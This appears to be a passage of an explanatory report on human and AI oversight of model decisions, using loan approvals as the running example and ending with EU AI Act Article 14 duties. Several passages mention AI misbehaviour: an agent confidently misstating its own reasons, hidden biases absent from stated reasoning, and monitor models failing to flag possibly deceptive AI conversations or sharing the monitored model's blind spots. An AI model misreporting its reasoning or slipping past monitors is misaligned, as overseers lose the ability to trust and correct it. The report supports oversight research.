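Review by the same officer can make decisions much more accurate when the model is poor, but much less accurate when it is good. Review reduces errors only if c / f is greater than (1 − e) / e, where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the officer catches, and f is the share of its right decisions that the officer overrules. With a 10% error rate, c must be more than nine times f, and with a 2% error rate, more than 49 times.

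In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who judged exam answers with a full reasoning trace rejected 46% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. If each rejection reversed a yes-or-no decision, reviewers like these would improve accuracy only when the model was wrong more than about 35% of the time. Most of the participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, so a reviewer with relevant expertise, such as an experienced loan officer reviewing loan decisions, should do better.

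But experts also add errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first diagnosed an image alone and then saw an AI's recommendation. They rejected it in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own diagnosis, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the other 71, so the figures don't show how many errors the rejections caused. When the clinicians accepted the recommendation, they were right 95.9% of the time.

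A lender can estimate c and f for its own officers by mixing in old applications whose correct outcome it knows.

### Explaining every case

If officers review an explanation for every decision, they have a chance to catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. The main weakness is that people given this much to read tend to skim or skip it.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about supervising software agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming work. Most of the developers never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who did usually only glanced at it. One said an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and added, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know."

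The developers relied on quicker checks. They read the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan, ran tests, and skimmed summaries of the changes. Only the tests give evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work, and they can only catch problems in the cases they cover. Some developers trusted the agent when the material was unfamiliar. One shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. But developers checked more carefully when the stakes were higher, and another reported reading and approving every line of code for serious projects.

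Many people also did much of their oversight before the agent started, by blocking dangerous actions, agreeing on a plan or splitting the work into small pieces. A lender could similarly cap the loans a model may approve on its own.

These are self-reports from the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made close monitoring less necessary than for long ones.

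EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that wasn't programmed for fairness as one that was. The experiment tested human oversight in general, so it can't show whether a good explanation would have exposed the unfair model.

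People may also be worst at correcting the most serious mistakes, so human overseers may not catch even absurd decisions. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) reports that people monitoring recommendations were less likely to adjust those with larger errors than those with smaller ones, and made smaller adjustments when they did.

### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Lenders can use the model's stated confidence to choose which cases loan officers review, and show explanations only for those. The officers then don't have to infer the model's confidence, and they can spend more time on each case they review.

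Jain and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for giving people the cases where a model has low confidence. A fact-checking model rated 1,918 sentences from AI responses as accurate or inaccurate, up to 50 times each. Its confidence on each sentence was the share of ratings that agreed with the most common one. People then took over the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower.

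| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 uncertain ones | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences it was unsure about (71.3% against 60.5%). The human ratings were majority votes among several people, which a lender with one officer per case wouldn't have. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the estimated gains may be slightly too high.

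The main weakness is that confident errors can escape review. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people reviewed. The other 125 were not reviewed, so even perfect reviewers would have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%.

Reviewing a selection can still work better than reviewing everything. The 280 sentences were 14.6% of the total and contained 47% of the errors. The table applies these proportions to 1,000 reasoning traces with 100 wrong answers, again assuming that the officer catches half of the errors and overrules 5% of the right answers.

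| | Every case | Uncertain cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Traces read | 1,000 | 146 |
| Reading time | 350 hours | 51 hours |
| Errors fixed | 50 | 24 |
| Errors added | 45 | 5 |
| Errors left | 95 | 81 |

Reviewing only the uncertain cases corrects fewer errors than reviewing every case, but it introduces so few new ones that fewer errors remain, and it takes about a seventh of the time. But if officers never overruled a right answer, reviewing every case would leave 50 errors and reviewing only the uncertain ones would leave 76. The calculation also assumes that officers do as well on uncertain cases as on the rest, though uncertain cases are probably harder.

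Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they are shown, as Jain and colleagues found when they tested nine displays. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, but did not significantly change it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to 84–86%, when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. An officer reviewing an uncertain application may therefore judge it more accurately from the applicant's documents than from the model's argument for its decision.

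This advantage may not last. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

Selective review also depends on the AI's confidence being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested selective review on a wider range of questions and raised accuracy from 68.9% to only 69.3%, a gain the study couldn't distinguish from chance. The AI was wrong and the human majority right in only 8.9% of cases, so even perfect selection couldn't have added more than 8.9 percentage points. On three sets of questions about deception, the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, so a reviewer looking for deceptive behaviour would have gained nothing from checking the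 low-confidence cases first.

Using confidence to choose which cases to review also leaves many errors among the accepted outputs when the underlying model is weak. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that made about 1,425 errors. It sent 27.7% of cases to review, which contained about 861 of the errors, and accepted the other 564. The paper estimates that reviewers would fix about 603 errors if they corrected 70% of those they received. But no clinician tested this scenario, and the estimate leaves out any mistakes reviewers might introduce into the roughly 520 correct outputs they also received.

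### Being told that the model is unsure

People may also decide differently because they know the model has left a decision to them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians treating patients who had trouble breathing. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For one group, the software withheld the AI's wrong predictions (and a few right ones) and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

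| For the predictions the software would withhold | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions stopped them from causing unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or paid more attention to the conditions with predictions shown. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for the others, though this comparison was exploratory.

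The software used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so real systems would select less well. The clinicians also saw no explanation for the missing predictions. A lender that shows officers both the model's decision and its low confidence might avoid this problem, but it shouldn't assume that officers treat a flagged application like any other.

### Letting another model read the explanations

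A second model can read a 5,000-word trace in seconds and report anything suspicious to a person. It may also use the text better than people do. In one simulation test, explanations helped language models predict another model's answers far more than they helped people, and a simple program that counted hedges separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

But someone has to check the second model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared eight models' judgements with people's consensus on 100 samples. The models it reports in detail disagreed with the consensus on 4% to 10% of the 79 samples where people were confident, and on 24% to 48% of the 21 where people were unsure. With only 21 samples, each disagreement adds almost 5 percentage points to a model's rate, and the people may have been wrong on some of them. Even so, the second model is least dependable on unclear cases, where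 a lender would most want its help.

The second model can also report on the wrong thing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a model that split questions into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This helped with questions about long texts but did not improve people's accuracy on conversations in which an AI might be acting deceptively. For those conversations, the model produced questions about the topic, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The same paper warns that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the model it monitors. For example, if both models were trained on similar loan records, both may fail to flag that a postcode counts against an applicant.

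An officer can check the second model by reading a random sample of the cases it passed. If 300 cases contain no errors, the error rate among all passed cases is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time. This estimate assumes that the officer recognises every error. Reading 300 long traces takes about 105 hours, but the lender doesn't have to repeat the check for each batch. It should repeat it when either model changes.

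Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was a second model reporting to people, so their results also bear on what such a report should contain. An officer can check a report that quotes the suspicious sentence and the document it contradicts, but will be tempted to agree with one that contains only the conclusion "no problems found".

### What explanations are still good for

A lender may have good reasons to keep explanations even if officers can't infer the model's confidence from them.

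Explanations can expose systematic faults. A saliency map that highlights snow shows that a model tells wolves from huskies by the background, and that finding applies to every future prediction. Suppose a fault affects 5% of decisions and shows up in their explanations. An auditor who reads 60 randomly chosen explanations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected case. If the auditor recognises the fault only one time in three, they need to read about 180, which is still manageable. Auditing is therefore a better use of reading time than approving each decision, but it can't find faults that the explanations omit. *Biases in the Blind Spot* is about biases that influence a model's answers without appearing in its stated reasons.

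Explanations can also help people contest decisions. A rejected applicant who learns that the model counted an unpaid debt against them can show that they repaid it. The applicant often knows the facts better than the officer does, and can correct them without knowing whether the model's confidence was 54% or 93%. But the explanation has to be faithful, or the applicant may spend weeks disproving a reason that had no effect on the decision.

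Officers may learn a model's limits by reading explanations and then finding out whether the decisions were right. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' paper described gradually learning what an agent usually gets wrong, which helped the developer decide how much guidance to give it. Without feedback on outcomes, an officer might learn only what the model's explanations usually look like.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which hundreds of child-protection workers made real decisions, and concludes that algorithms can improve decisions even when workers don't follow the predictions by rote. The workers used the tool in groups, which may have contributed to its success. The trial is good evidence that human judgement and an algorithm can work well together in the field, but it doesn't show that explanations were the reason.

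### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider has to supply a system that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

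- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

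Explanations are one way to help overseers interpret an output, but Article 14 doesn't prescribe a bar chart, a confidence score or any other format. It also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A lender could give officers charts, training and a button to overrule the model, and the officers might still miss most of its mistakes.

Awareness of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Qazi and colleagues in which biased or overconfident AI output lowered clinicians' accuracy even after training in AI literacy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a more demanding standard, which judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and counts the risks that human intervention adds. The officer who increased the number of errors from 20 to 59 would fail that standard even if they understood the model well.

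The high-risk duties, including Article 14, don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets these dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or safety components of them | 2 August 2028 |

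The duties generally apply to systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could keep using an older loan model without meeting Article 14 as long as its design did not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.
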